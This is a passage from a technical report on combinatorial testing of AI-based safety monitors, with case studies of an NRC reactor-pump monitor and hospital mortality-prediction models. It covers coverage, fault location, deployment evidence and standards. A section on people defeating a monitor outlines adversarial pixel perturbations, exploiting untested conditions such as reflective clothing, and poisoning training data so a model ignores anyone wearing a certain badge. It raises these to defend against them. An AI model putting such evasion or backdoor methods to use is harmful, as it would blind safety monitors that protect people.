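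When failures are intermittent, a passed test also can't reliably rule out the combinations it contains. A monitor that fails half the time with a certain combination may pass a test that contains it, and the tester would then wrongly rule out the real cause. The method by Ji and colleagues would do this too, since it gives every combination in a passed test a probability of zero. For a trained model, it is safer to compare how often the monitor fails with and without the combination.

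### Locating arrays

If the team has to plan all its tests in advance, for example because it has booked a test track for one week, it can use a locating array. In the simplest kind, no two pairs of values occur in the same set of tests, so if one pair causes all the failures, the set of failed tests identifies it. A detecting array is stricter because, whichever pair is faulty, every other pair occurs in at least one test without it. This prevents the tester from mistaking a faulty pair for a harmless one, even if there are more faults than expected.

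*Constrained Detecting Arrays* (Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya, 2021) compares covering, locating and detecting arrays for a shopping app with four factors and 72 full combinations. When constraints are ignored, the covering array has 13 tests, the locating array 19 and the detecting array 24.

For systems whose results vary, *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023) requires the patterns to differ in several tests, so that one misleading result doesn't point to the wrong cause. Allowing for two faulty pairs at once makes the arrays much harder to build. With 20 factors of three values each, there are 1,710 pairs of values and about 1.5 million ways to choose two of them. Checking each of these choices against every other takes more than a trillion comparisons.

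### Fault location on AI systems

In May 2025, Lanus and Freeman wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had applied combinatorial fault location to AI-enabled systems. However, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2020) had adapted fault location methods to explain the decisions of AI models in *Combinatorial Methods for Explainable AI*. Kampel, Simos and colleagues examined the idea further in *An exploration of combinatorial testing-based approaches to fault localization for explainable AI*.

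In *A Combinatorial Approach to Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021) applied combinatorial testing to VGG16, an image classifier. They divided each picture into up to about 25 segments and treated each segment as a factor that was either visible or blacked out. A test "failed" if the classifier's answer changed. They ran the tests in a pairwise array and gave the results to BEN, a fault-location tool, which ranks suspect combinations and generates further tests until it finds a combination that seems to cause the change.

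Blacking out only the segments that BEN identified changed the answer for 24 of 50 pictures. The full procedure, which could black out more segments if necessary, changed it for 44. This helps show which parts of a picture a model relies on, but a changed answer is not necessarily an error, because a model should stop answering "dog" when the dog is blacked out.

*From Failure to Alignment* comes closer to what a monitor's tester needs, though it doesn't use combinatorial fault location. In each experiment, the team fixed some conditions and varied others, then grouped the failures by the conditions they shared. The fog experiment had only five runs for each type of pedestrian. A failure that occurs in 10% of such crossings has a 59% chance of not appearing in five runs. The pedestrian example by Ji and colleagues, revised in March 2026, uses an assumed cause. There still seems to be no published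 case of anyone using a locating array to find the cause of a trained monitor's misses.

Even a correctly identified combination may not be enough to fix the problem. A monitor can consist of several models, such as one that finds people and another that predicts where they will walk. *SETA* points out that a test of the whole system can reveal a failure but not which component caused it. To find that component, engineers also have to examine what each one passes to the next.

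### Covering outputs instead of inputs

Rihani (2026), in *Reverse N-Wise Output-Oriented Testing for AI/ML and Quantum Computing Systems*, proposes covering combinations of outputs. He argues that a set of tests can cover the inputs well and still leave out important kinds of behaviour, such as predictions made with low confidence. His method has three steps:

1. Divide the model's outputs into classes, such as low, medium and high confidence.
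2. Build a covering array whose factors are these kinds of output.
3. For each row, search for an input that makes the model produce that combination.

He tried it on a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The five output factors were the prediction, the confidence, whether the confidence was too high or too low, and whether the model favoured one sex or age group. He then introduced eight faults:

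| Method | Tests | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of inputs | 25 | 3 |
| Random | 25 | 2 |
| Random | 189 | 6 |
| Pairs of outputs | 189 | 8 |

The comparison with input pairs is unfair because the output method used more than seven times as many tests. When the output method and random testing used the same number of tests, the output method found two more faults. The experiment also favoured the output method because the faults concerned confidence, fairness and errors near the decision boundary, which are almost the same properties as the output factors.

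Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The five output factors have only 162 full combinations, so covering each one once would take fewer than 189 tests. Rihani also reports 322 covered pairs per test, although a test with five outputs contains only ten pairs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that covering outputs finds more faults.

The idea may still be useful for monitors. The output factors could be how far the score is from the threshold, how long the alarm takes and whether it flickers. The search would look for inputs that score just below the threshold, which an input array may not contain. This approach doesn't solve the oracle problem, because someone still has to decide whether each input is dangerous. The search may also produce unrealistic inputs. After retraining, the same inputs may no longer give the required outputs, so the team would have to search again,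 whereas it could reuse the tests from an input array.

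## Two monitors examined: a reactor pump and a hospital patient

Two published evaluations show what combinatorial testing could add. One tested the reactor-pump monitor built at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the other tested models that estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital. Neither team used a covering array, but both described their tests in enough detail to work out which combinations they tried.

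### The pump monitor and its 27 test runs

The simulated boiling water reactor has two recirculation pumps, A and B, which drive water through the core. Villarreal and colleagues recorded 46 parameters from the simulator and used expert judgement to pick seven for the monitor: reactor power and, for each pump, the flow and the pressures at the upper and lower seals.

The monitor consists of two neural networks, a detector and a classifier. The detector was trained on data from about four hours of normal operation at full power and raises an alarm when its reconstruction error is too large. The classifier then labels the fault as one of six malfunctions: a runaway, an upper seal failure or a lower seal failure in each pump. It has no label for normal operation, so it also assigns a fault to every false alarm.

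To train the classifier, the team simulated each malfunction at 500 severities, from 0.1% to 50% in steps of 0.1%. They then tested the two networks together in 27 simulated one-hour runs. With the doubled alarm threshold described earlier, the monitor detected and correctly labelled the malfunction in all 27. The delay averaged 7.4 seconds and exceeded ten seconds in roughly a fifth of the runs. The 95th percentile was 42.5 seconds, but with so few runs that figure depends on the one or two slowest.

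Had the runs been random draws from real operation, 27 successes would put the miss rate below about 10.5% with 95% confidence. They were not, and several details make the result weaker than it looks:

- The test severities (0.1, 1, 10, 25 and 50%) are all among the 500 used to produce the classifier's data, and about 80% of those data went into training. Most runs therefore repeated a malfunction and severity that the classifier had already seen, and only the timing was new.
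- Every malfunction began instantly. Villarreal and colleagues are uncertain how the classifier would respond to one that develops slowly, as wear often does.
- They measured the delay as the absolute difference between the start of the malfunction and the alarm. An alarm five seconds early, which is a false alarm, would count the same as one five seconds late.

The evidence on false alarms is also thin. Excluding run 5, which had several malfunctions, the runs together contain 500 minutes of normal operation before the malfunction begins. Even if the monitor raised no false alarms in that time, the true rate could be as high as about nine a day, at 95% confidence.

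The higher threshold also makes the monitor less sensitive. The average error in normal operation was 0.62, and the threshold is twice the largest error, so it must be above 1.24. A fault that only doubled the average error would not raise an alarm. The monitor did detect the 0.1% malfunctions it was tested on, so even these must have disturbed the signals enough to push the error above the threshold.

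### Which combinations the runs covered

Villarreal and colleagues did not design their runs combinatorially or calculate coverage. The figures below come from applying the coverage formula to their published list of runs.

The list has three factors: the malfunction (six values), its severity (five) and its start time (10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 minutes into the run). The calculation leaves out run 5, in which the team introduced and removed a seal failure three times and then introduced it a fourth time, more severely each time. That run is a sequence of events, so it does not fit a model with one malfunction per test. The other 26 runs give:

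| Combination | Possible | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction and severity | 30 | 25 |
| Malfunction and start time | 30 | 26 |
| Severity and start time | 25 | 8 |
| All pairs | 85 | 59 (69%) |
| All triples | 150 | 26 (17%) |

Thirty runs would have been enough to cover every pair. Number the malfunctions from 0 to 5, and the severities and start times from 0 to 4. Run each malfunction once at each severity, and choose the start time by adding the two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 5. The start times, in minutes, are then:

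| Malfunction | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Pump A runaway | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| 1: Pump A upper seal | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 10 |
| 2: Pump A lower seal | 20 | 25 | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| 3: Pump B runaway | 25 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 4: Pump B upper seal | 30 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 5: Pump B lower seal | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |

Each cell is one run. Every row and every column contains all five start times, so each malfunction occurs at each time, and so does each severity. No smaller set would cover every pair, because malfunction and severity alone have 30 combinations.

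To fill the gaps afterwards, the team would need at least 17 more runs, because the 26 runs lack 17 pairs of severity and start time and each new run can supply only one of them. Seventeen are enough if the team chooses the malfunctions carefully, which makes 43 runs in total. Planning for coverage from the start would have taken only 30.

Neither design covers many triples: the 30 planned runs contain only 30 of the 150.

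### Which gaps could matter

The lowest coverage figure, 8 of 25 for severity and start time, is probably the least worrying. The reactor is in a steady state before the malfunction, so whether a seal fails after 10 or 20 minutes should make little difference.

But the runs can't confirm this, because small malfunctions (0.1% and 1%) always start at 10 or 15 minutes and large ones (25% and 50%) at 25 or 30. If the signals drifted slowly during the hour, later malfunctions might be easier to detect just because they came later, and the monitor would then look more sensitive to severity than it is.

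Four of the five missing pairs of malfunction and severity are seal failures at 50%. These should be easier to detect than the 25% failures that the monitor detected, although a large failure might affect both seal pressures and make the malfunction harder to classify.

The fifth is a 0.1% failure of pump A's lower seal. This one deserves a test because the smallest faults are the most likely to stay below the doubled threshold. The other three seals each have a run at 0.1%, but the list has two runs at 1% for this seal, so the gap may be a misprint. If one of those two was at 0.1%, the runs cover 60 of the 85 pairs.

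A larger gap is that the list treats "malfunction" as a single factor, like climate in the ISO table, so no test can contain two malfunctions at once. Treating each of the six malfunctions as a separate factor, present or absent, would add 15 possible double faults, some of them plausible, such as both seals of one pump failing together. The classifier gives only one label, so the team would first have to decide what the right answer is for a double fault.

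### Adding reactor power

All the runs took place at full power. Villarreal and colleagues note that a reactor can also operate normally at reduced power, for example before refuelling, and that they did not test the detector under those conditions.

Suppose the input model includes reactor power as a fourth factor with three levels. Pairing these levels with the 16 values of the other factors adds 48 pairs, for a total of 133. Of the new pairs, the existing runs cover only the 16 that include full power, so coverage falls from 69% to 56% (75 of 133).

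These missing pairs are the most likely to matter physically, because the pumps and the power affect each other. The NRC describes several reactor designs in which core flow depends on the speed of the recirculation pumps. NRC's *Issue 151*, in discussing emergency pump shutoffs, explains that when the flow drops, more steam forms in the core and the power falls. A flow that is normal at reduced power could therefore signal trouble at full power. A runaway may also look different at reduced power, because a slow-running pump has more room to speed up.

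The new factor need not increase the number of runs. In the 30-run design, the power level can depend on the remainder when the severity number plus twice the malfunction number is divided by 5. Remainders 0 and 3 get full power, 1 and 4 get medium power, and 2 gets low power. The 30 runs then cover all 133 pairs. A team that wanted to keep the original 26 runs could arrange the 17 extra runs, at medium and low power, to cover all the missing pairs.

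A successful detection at reduced power would by itself be weak evidence that the monitor works, though. The detector was trained only on full-power operation, so it might treat any other power level as abnormal and raise the alarm before the malfunction starts. The team would also need runs without a malfunction at each power level to check for false alarms.

### The leak that the signals did not show

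After the main tests, Villarreal and colleagues simulated a seventh malfunction, a leak in a heat exchanger tube. The detector could not distinguish the leak from normal operation. They concluded that the seven signals did not reflect it.

No array built from the original input model would have revealed this problem, whatever its strength, because the model did not include a heat exchanger leak. Even testing all 150 combinations, or all 450 with three power levels, would have missed it. Once the leak is added to the model, a single test is enough to expose the problem.

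The leak also shows a limit of detectors that learn only from normal operation. Such a detector looks for any departure from normal, so it can find faults that nobody has described to it, but only if they change the signals it receives. If the leak leaves all seven signals unchanged, neither a lower threshold nor more training on those signals would help. The monitor would need another input, which may be among the 39 parameters that the simulator recorded but the team did not use.

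The team also trained a new classifier to recognise the leak along with the six original malfunctions, using the same seven signals. It performed worse than the old one, and adding the leak affected how well it learned the original six. Anyone who adds a fault to a classifier therefore has to repeat the earlier tests, even those unrelated to the new fault.

A simple check before training could catch this kind of gap. The team can simulate each fault in the hazard analysis once and see whether any of the monitor's inputs change by more than their normal variation. Seven short simulations would have covered the faults in the NRC study, though the check can cover the leak only if someone has thought to include it in the hazard analysis.

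### Test patients for hospital models

*Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) examined models that use the first 48 hours of intensive care data to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The main training set was MIMIC-III, a collection of US hospital records. It contained 21,139 cases, of which 13.2% were deaths. A second set came from eICU, another US collection.

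Most of the detailed results concern three models:

- logistic regression, which adds up the inputs with a fixed weight for each
- an LSTM, a neural network that processes the measurements hour by hour
- a channel-wise LSTM, a network about 20 times as large that first processes each kind of measurement separately

In the tests, an estimated risk of death above 22% counts as an alarm.

Ordinary held-out data contain few patients with extreme readings, so the team created artificial ones. They started from the records of five patients who had survived, chosen for their healthy readings. They replaced one or more vital signs with values that fluctuated around a chosen level for all 48 hours, and left the rest of the record unchanged. They produced most of their 177,507 test patients by moving that level through the range seen in the hospital data and repeating this for different signs.

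The paper's best-known result is that the models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries. Virginia Tech's announcement, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, says that 66% of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed if such models were in use. The evidence is much narrower than that, as the figure apparently comes from tests with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates a patient's eye, verbal and motor responses. The tables in Pias's doctoral dissertation, *Methodologies for Systematic Evaluation and Targeted Mitigation of Deficiencies* (2025), give both neural networks an accuracy of 33.33% on these tests and logistic regression 100%. Two different networks would be unlikely to get exactly a third of a large test set right, so the figure may rest on only a few cases.

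In the coma tests, the channel-wise network estimated a 58% risk of death for a patient with normal eye and verbal responses but an abnormal motor response to pain. When the patient had no motor response at all, which is worse, the estimate fell to 1%. This violates the relation described earlier, that a worse condition must not lower the score. The scale has only 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 combinations, and the team generated all of them for each of the five patients, so these tests didn't need a covering array.

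### One abnormal sign at a time

The table below gives the three models' accuracy when the team varied a single vital sign. Some of the tests use normal values, so a model that never raises an alarm gets those right. The second column gives a rough, unpublished estimate of how many, calculated from the critical ranges that Pias lists.

| Sign varied | No alarms at all | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
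|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 13% | 59% | 65% | 13% |
| Temperature | 23% | 46% | 59% | 23% |
| Diastolic pressure | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Systolic pressure | 25% | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| Oxygen saturation | 11% | 39% | 11% | 11% |
| Glucose | 33% | 34% | 34% | 34% |

The channel-wise network's scores match the second column almost exactly for every sign except systolic pressure. Its published average of 22.4% therefore seems to come almost entirely from raising no alarm when the patient was fine, and it detected hardly any of the dangerous values. None of the three models seems to have responded to dangerous glucose or diastolic pressure, and only logistic regression responded to low oxygen.

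These failures involve one factor each. Testing every value once would reveal them, and a covering array of any strength does that automatically.

However, the labels make some of the results hard to interpret. The team counted a test patient as a death if a vital sign stayed in a critical range, and took these ranges mostly from medical literature. Two doctors reviewed only 18 of the cases. For diastolic pressure, the lower of the two blood pressure readings, the critical range includes everything up to 60, but three of the five real patients averaged about 55 or 56, and all three survived. The critical range also includes everything from 120 up. The five patients' average systolic (upper) pressures were between 106 and 122, so nearly all the tests with high diastolic pressure had it above the systolic pressure, which is impossible.

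A model that raises no alarm in such cases is not necessarily wrong. The evidence of error is stronger for oxygen saturation, because few doctors would dispute that a patient who stays far below 90% is in danger. But no living patient could have a saturation near zero for two days with a normal pulse. Constraints between the vital signs would have removed these tests.

### Several abnormal signs together

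Pias and colleagues also changed six signs at once: both blood pressures, glucose, breathing rate, heart rate and temperature. In one set of tests all six were critically high, and in the other all six were critically low. The models' accuracy was:

| Test | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign varied (average) | 38% | 38% | 22% |
| All six high | 0.15% | 23% | 40% |
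| All six low | 12% | 69% | 98% |

The channel-wise network, which barely responded to single dangerous values, recognised nearly all the patients with six low ones. The small effects of each sign may have added up until they crossed the threshold. Testing only these extreme patients would have made the network seem quite good at recognising low readings. The study's breast cancer model, which predicts five-year survival, behaved similarly. It raised no alert for any tumour size when only the size changed, but it did for at least 90% of cases when size, number of affected lymph nodes and grade were all at their worst.

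Logistic regression, by contrast, responded to some single abnormal signs, but when all six were high, it gave each test patient a lower risk than the healthy patient its data came from. This happened because 13 of the model's 17 measurements, including temperature, had negative weights, so a high value for one sign could cancel the increase in risk from another.

Suppose a healthy patient has a score s of −3. Logistic regression converts this to a risk of 1/(1 + e^−s), or about 5%. If fast breathing adds 2 to the score, the risk rises to 27% and the model raises an alarm. If a fever then subtracts 1, the risk drops to 12% and the alarm disappears. The model passes the test with fast breathing alone but misses a patient who has both. These weights are invented, but temperature did have a strongly negative weight in the study. This is a two-factor interaction fault. It can occur even though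 the model only adds up its inputs, because the alarm depends on a threshold.

The neural networks could be erratic too. Two of the cases the doctors reviewed were quite similar, with very low blood pressure, glucose and oxygen, a slow pulse and rapid breathing. The doctors' estimates of the risk of death averaged 85% for the first and 87.5% for the second, while the LSTM's estimates were 8% and 61%.

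In a further test, the team generated 12 simulated patients who got worse over the 48 hours. The LSTM recognised eight of them, and the other two models recognised four each. The comparison may favour the LSTM, because the team created these patients by following the LSTM's gradient, the direction of change that raises its estimate fastest. Following the gradient is still a useful complement to fixed test values, for the same reason as the searches used on driving systems.

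### What a pairwise design would add

The six signs can each be low, normal or high, which gives 3^6 = 729 full combinations and 135 pairs of values. Patients with all six signs high or all six low make up 72% of the study's test patients but cover only two of the 729 combinations.

The team also varied three pairs of signs jointly: breathing and heart rate, the two blood pressures, and glucose and diastolic pressure. With these and the tests of single signs, the main sets cover 111 of the 135 pairs of values, or 82%. This figure, too, is a separate calculation, based on the paper's description. In all 24 missing pairs, one sign is too high and the other too low. A few of the cases shown to the doctors include such pairs, such as fast breathing with low blood pressure, but none combines a fast heartbeat with low blood pressure, a common warning sign of shock.

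Without constraints, 12 test patients can cover all 135 pairs, though the team would have to exclude impossible patients, such as one with low systolic and high diastolic pressure. The main advantage of such a small set is that doctors could review every case. The two doctors in the study looked at 18 test patients, so reviewing 12 would have been feasible, and their judgement would have replaced the rough labels. Saving computer time matters less, because running all 729 combinations for each of the five original patients would take 3,645 tests, about 2% of the number the team ran.

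A pairwise design would also help explain failures. When logistic regression misses a patient with six high readings, the result does not show which readings cancelled the warning. In a covering array, fast breathing occurs with a fever in some tests and without it in others, so the pattern of alarms can narrow down the cause. A few follow-up tests could identify the cause if the array does not.

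One array built on one patient would not be enough, because the effect of a vital sign can depend on the rest of the record. The team could repeat the array with patients of different ages and diagnoses, or add age and diagnosis as factors. All five patients in the study had healthy readings and normal coma scores, so the tests show little about seriously ill patients who get worse, a common situation in intensive care.

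### Comparing the two cases

The NRC team had few tests but knew the right answer to each, because they had introduced the malfunctions themselves. The hospital team could generate as many test patients as they liked, but could not be sure which of them should have set off an alarm. A covering array would therefore mainly save simulator runs for the pump monitor, and would save doctors' time for the hospital models.

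Both evaluations also started from a narrow set of normal conditions. The pump runs all began from the same simulator state, and the basic hospital tests used five patients. Any condition that stayed the same throughout an evaluation, such as full power, is a factor with one value, and the results don't show how the monitor performs at other values.

The most serious failures in both cases came from a single value, either a leak or a dangerous vital sign. A team could look for such failures with one test per value before testing combinations of values. The fault in logistic regression is the clearest example of what these single-value tests can miss.

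These single-value failures have different causes and remedies. The pump monitor had no signal that showed the leak. The hospital models did receive the oxygen readings but had not learned what a low one means. Pias and colleagues tried giving more weight to the deaths in the training data and adding artificial examples of them, but neither helped much. Pias later built medical rules into the training and reports 94 to 99% accuracy in detecting patients with severely abnormal glucose. A hospital could also run a conventional fixed-limit alarm alongside the model to catch any single reading that is far out of range.

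A tester can tell the two kinds of failure apart by comparing the monitor's inputs with and without the danger. If the inputs look the same, the monitor needs another sensor. If they clearly differ and the score doesn't change, the fault is in the model.

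## Deciding whether to deploy

When a monitor has passed every test in a covering array of strength t, its developers can claim that they found no failure in any interaction of t factors in their input model. This claim describes only the test results, but to decide whether to deploy the monitor, they need to know how it will behave in service. That requires further assumptions and some evidence that a covering array cannot supply.

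### From passed tests to a claim about the monitor

A stronger claim would be that no combination of up to t listed values makes the monitor fail. The passed tests support this claim only under several assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The input model includes every factor and value that matters | Hazard analysis, incident records, and a search for inputs with the same values but different results |
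| The monitor behaves alike throughout each range | Tests at several points in the range, including near its ends |
| The constraints exclude only impossible combinations | A written reason for each, checked against recordings from the field |
| Each input really contains the conditions in its row | Inspection of the images or signals, and comparison of simulated inputs with real ones |
| The oracle recognises wrong answers | A second expert, or a trial in which the team gives the oracle deliberately wrong answers |
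| The tests were numerous enough to reveal intermittent failures | A count of the different examples of each interaction |
| The tested monitor is the one that will go into service | A record of the weights, threshold, software and sensors |

The hardest claim to support is that the input model is complete, because no test result can confirm it. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) write in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* that whether combinatorial testing works on machine learning depends mainly on the choice of factors and values.

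The team also needs more examples of each interaction if it wants to catch every faulty one. As calculated earlier, 29 different examples of an interaction give a 95% chance of catching a monitor that fails on it 10% of the time. But if the monitor fails this often on each of ten interactions, there is a 38% chance that it passes all the tests for at least one of them. Suppose the team wants a 95% chance of catching every such interaction among the 720 pairs in a model with ten factors of four values. It then needs n examples of each pair, where 720 × 0.9^n is no more than 0.05, so n must be at least 91. That means at least 1,456 tests instead of 464.

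Even if every assumption is well supported, the claim does not cover failures that occur only when more than t conditions combine. Such failures are uncommon in ordinary software, but there seem to be no comparable data for trained monitors.

How much evidence is needed to deploy a monitor depends on what it does. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how far the system acts without people. If a failure could be serious but people have time to check the output first, the regulators want a robust checking process. If there is no time, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to compensate when it fails. However, having an operator review a monitor's output protects against false alarms much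 better than against misses, because a miss raises no alarm for the operator to check.

### What the test report should state

People who did not run the tests have to be able to judge the argument. They need to know:

1. the version of the model, the alarm threshold, the sensors and the software that prepares the inputs
2. every factor and value, the range each value stands for, the points tested within it, and any conditions that stayed the same throughout
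3. the constraints and the reason for each, with impossible combinations listed separately from those the team judged unimportant
4. the strength, including any group of factors tested at a higher strength, and the coverage at the next strength up
5. where the inputs came from, and how the team checked that they matched their rows
6. the smallest number of different examples of any interaction, counted separately for dangerous and normal conditions
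7. the oracle, the permitted delay and the pass mark, and when the team set them
8. every miss and false alarm, including those the team later fixed
9. every interaction that the team did not test, or for which no test gave a clear verdict

The fourth item is there because "100% coverage" can be misleading. The nine tests for the pedestrian monitor cover all 54 pairs of values but only 36 of the 108 triples. The last item matters because a test without a verdict doesn't count toward coverage. If the simulator crashed during one of the nine tests, six pairs would remain untested and pair coverage would fall to 89%.

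### Failure rates and worst cases

The team has to estimate the monitor's failure rate from a random sample of operation, not from the covering array. A demanding target requires a very large sample. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one in 10,000 dangerous events, the team would need about 30,000 such events without a miss.

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that no method can currently quantify the failure probability of an AI component. Random sampling does give an upper limit on this probability, but only for the conditions and period sampled. If the surroundings change or the developers retrain the model, the limit may no longer hold.

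The regulators also consider that, for most AI systems, testing alone cannot provide significant assurance of safety. They suggest relying on the design of the surrounding system, for example by using conventional equipment to limit what the AI can do. A plant could keep its existing fixed-limit alarms and let the AI-based monitor only add alarms. If the AI missed a problem, the plant would still have the protection it had before, as long as the operators had not come to rely on the AI. A second copy of the monitor would help much less, because both copies would fail on the same input.

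The team can look for the worst case with a search like the one in the driving experiments described earlier. A search that finds no failure may have stopped too soon, so the team should report how many tests the search ran and where it started.

### People who try to defeat the monitor

Unlike a leak, an intruder can choose the conditions in which the monitor must detect it. Someone trying to get past the monitor needs only one input that it gets wrong, however rare that input would otherwise be, and coverage does not rule out such an input.

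The small changes in an adversarial example can leave every factor in the input model unchanged. A picture of a pedestrian on a dark, wet road still shows the same scene after someone slightly alters its pixels, so the original and altered pictures count as the same test.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to find these inputs. Suppose, for example, that a monitor's score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights changes every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers it by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1. If the changes went in random directions instead, most would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.01.

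An attacker can sometimes fool a monitor without knowing the model's weights. If a security camera has never been tested with reflective clothing, an intruder could try wearing some, and a published list of untested combinations would give them ideas. The nuclear regulators also warn of attacks through the training data. For example, someone could add pictures that teach the model to ignore anyone wearing a certain badge. The tests would reveal this only if they included the badge.

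The team therefore needs separate tests in which people try to defeat the monitor. It should report what they knew about the model, what they could alter and how long they tried. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020) treats adversarial testing separately from combinatorial testing, and part 7 of the newer ISO/IEC 42119 series covers red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

### What standards and regulators ask for

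ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 lists combinatorial testing among five ways to test an AI-based system without looking inside the model, and gives pairwise testing as an example. However, as a technical report, it offers guidelines and sets no requirements. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, criticises the report for describing combinatorial testing in a few sentences without explaining what testers need to do or whether the method works for images.

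The specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), requires teams to identify the risks of their AI system and choose suitable tests for those that testing can reduce. It includes a type of test that checks whether the data are representative. For test design, it refers to the general software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4, whose techniques include pairwise testing. A team can therefore choose a covering array if its risk assessment supports one. Part 3 of the series, on verification and validation, was still a draft in February 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

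Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which Davenport (2025) presents in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, requires the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for their purpose. Combinatorial coverage figures could help a developer argue that its data are complete, although a covering array is not a representative sample. The article does not specify an interaction strength or coverage percentage.

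A monitor can count as high-risk if it is a safety component, a term that *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* clarified in July 2026. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. An alarm for dangerous leaks would normally qualify, but software that only improves a pump's efficiency would not.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. For machinery, the Commission will instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

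Under the EU AI Act, a system is presumed to comply if it conforms to the harmonised standards, so those standards may determine how much test coverage developers have to show. By October 2026, only one of them had appeared, and it covers quality management.

The nuclear regulators' joint paper sets no requirements, gives no guidance, and does not mention combinatorial testing. A review by the Southwest Research Institute for the US regulator is more specific about data. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the institute found potential gaps in 71 of the regulator's guides and asked whether training data represent a range of conditions and multiple plant states. A developer could partly answer that question with a coverage figure.

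### Turning gaps into limits on use

If an interaction has not clearly passed, the team can test it, forbid use of the monitor in those conditions, provide a backup, or accept the risk and record why. The backup could be a conventional alarm or a person on watch.

A limit on use works only if someone can tell when it applies. A car can detect rain and darkness, so its maker can restrict the use of a braking system on unlit roads in the rain. The maker can't limit the system to pedestrians without reflective strips, because the car may not detect pedestrians who wear them. If a factor can't be observed in service, the team has to test its combinations with other factors or provide a backup that works whatever its value is.

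Even a few untested pairs can also rule out much of the operation. In the model with ten factors of four values, each input contains 45 of the 720 possible pairs of values. If tests have covered 95% of the pairs, the 36 missing ones are scattered at random, and all values are equally common, only about 9% of inputs contain no missing pair. With 99% coverage, or seven missing pairs, the share is still less than two thirds. In practice, the missing combinations are often rare, which makes the share higher, but the team should calculate it from field data before relying on restrictions.

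Moving a monitor to a new place can take it outside its limits even if its task stays the same. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of a plant that uses a camera system to detect fires in an auxiliary building and wants to reuse it in a room with safety equipment. The plant's team could use set-difference coverage to find the combinations in the new room that still need testing.

Conditions can also change within one plant. *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring for Inservice Testing* (Godbole, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US regulator, used separate simulator data for the beginning, middle and end of the reactor core's life to study the detection of leaks in coolant pumps. Tests from only one of these stages would not justify using a monitor throughout the core's life.

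### Flagging untested conditions in service

A deployed system could check automatically whether it is within its tested conditions:

1. Before deployment, the team stores a list of the interactions that the monitor has passed.
2. In service, other sensors or records supply the current value of each factor.
3. The software looks up every interaction of strength t in the current input. For pairs of ten factors, this takes 45 lookups.
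4. If any interaction is not on the list, the software warns the operator, switches on the backup and records the conditions for later testing.

The warning should never cancel an alarm, because real dangers may be most likely in unusual conditions.

The lookups are quick, but getting correct values for the factors is harder. If the system independently misreads each of ten factors 2% of the time, about 18% of inputs will have at least one wrong value. The system will then treat some untested conditions as tested and raise warnings for some tested ones. Leaving out factors that don't affect the monitor helps, and Lanus and Freeman suggest using their experiments on important factors to decide which to leave out.

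They say that combinatorial methods have been demonstrated mainly before deployment, and that monitoring in service is a proposed application. They also propose building the check into the AI itself, as part of a loop in which the system detects an anomaly, assesses its severity and cause, and guides the recovery. This would require fault-location methods like those described earlier.

The check also misses unfamiliar inputs made up of familiar pairs, as the experiment with rotated digits showed. A safety-critical system would therefore need other detectors that examine the signals or images directly. The Southwest Research Institute's review calls for active detection of anomalous outputs and of inputs that differ greatly from the development data.

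### What to retest after a change

Test results apply to a particular monitor in particular surroundings. How much the team has to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained model | All tests |
| New alarm threshold | All verdicts, using the saved scores where possible |
| New sensor | All tests, with inputs from the new sensor |
| New factor or value, same monitor | Tests of the new interactions |
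| Change in the surroundings | The random sample of operation, and tests of any new combinations |

Retraining can change any of the model's weights, so a model that passed a test before retraining may fail it afterwards. The pump classifier described earlier got worse at identifying the original faults when its developers added a new one. If the developers used failed tests as training data, the team also needs new test examples for the rows that failed, since the model may have learned only the examples it was trained on.

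The team can use the retest to cover more combinations. If the team shifts every clothing value in the nine pedestrian tests (0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0), the new tests still cover every pair and add 27 new triples, so the two sets together cover 63 of the 108. The team should still run the original tests to see whether retraining has broken anything.

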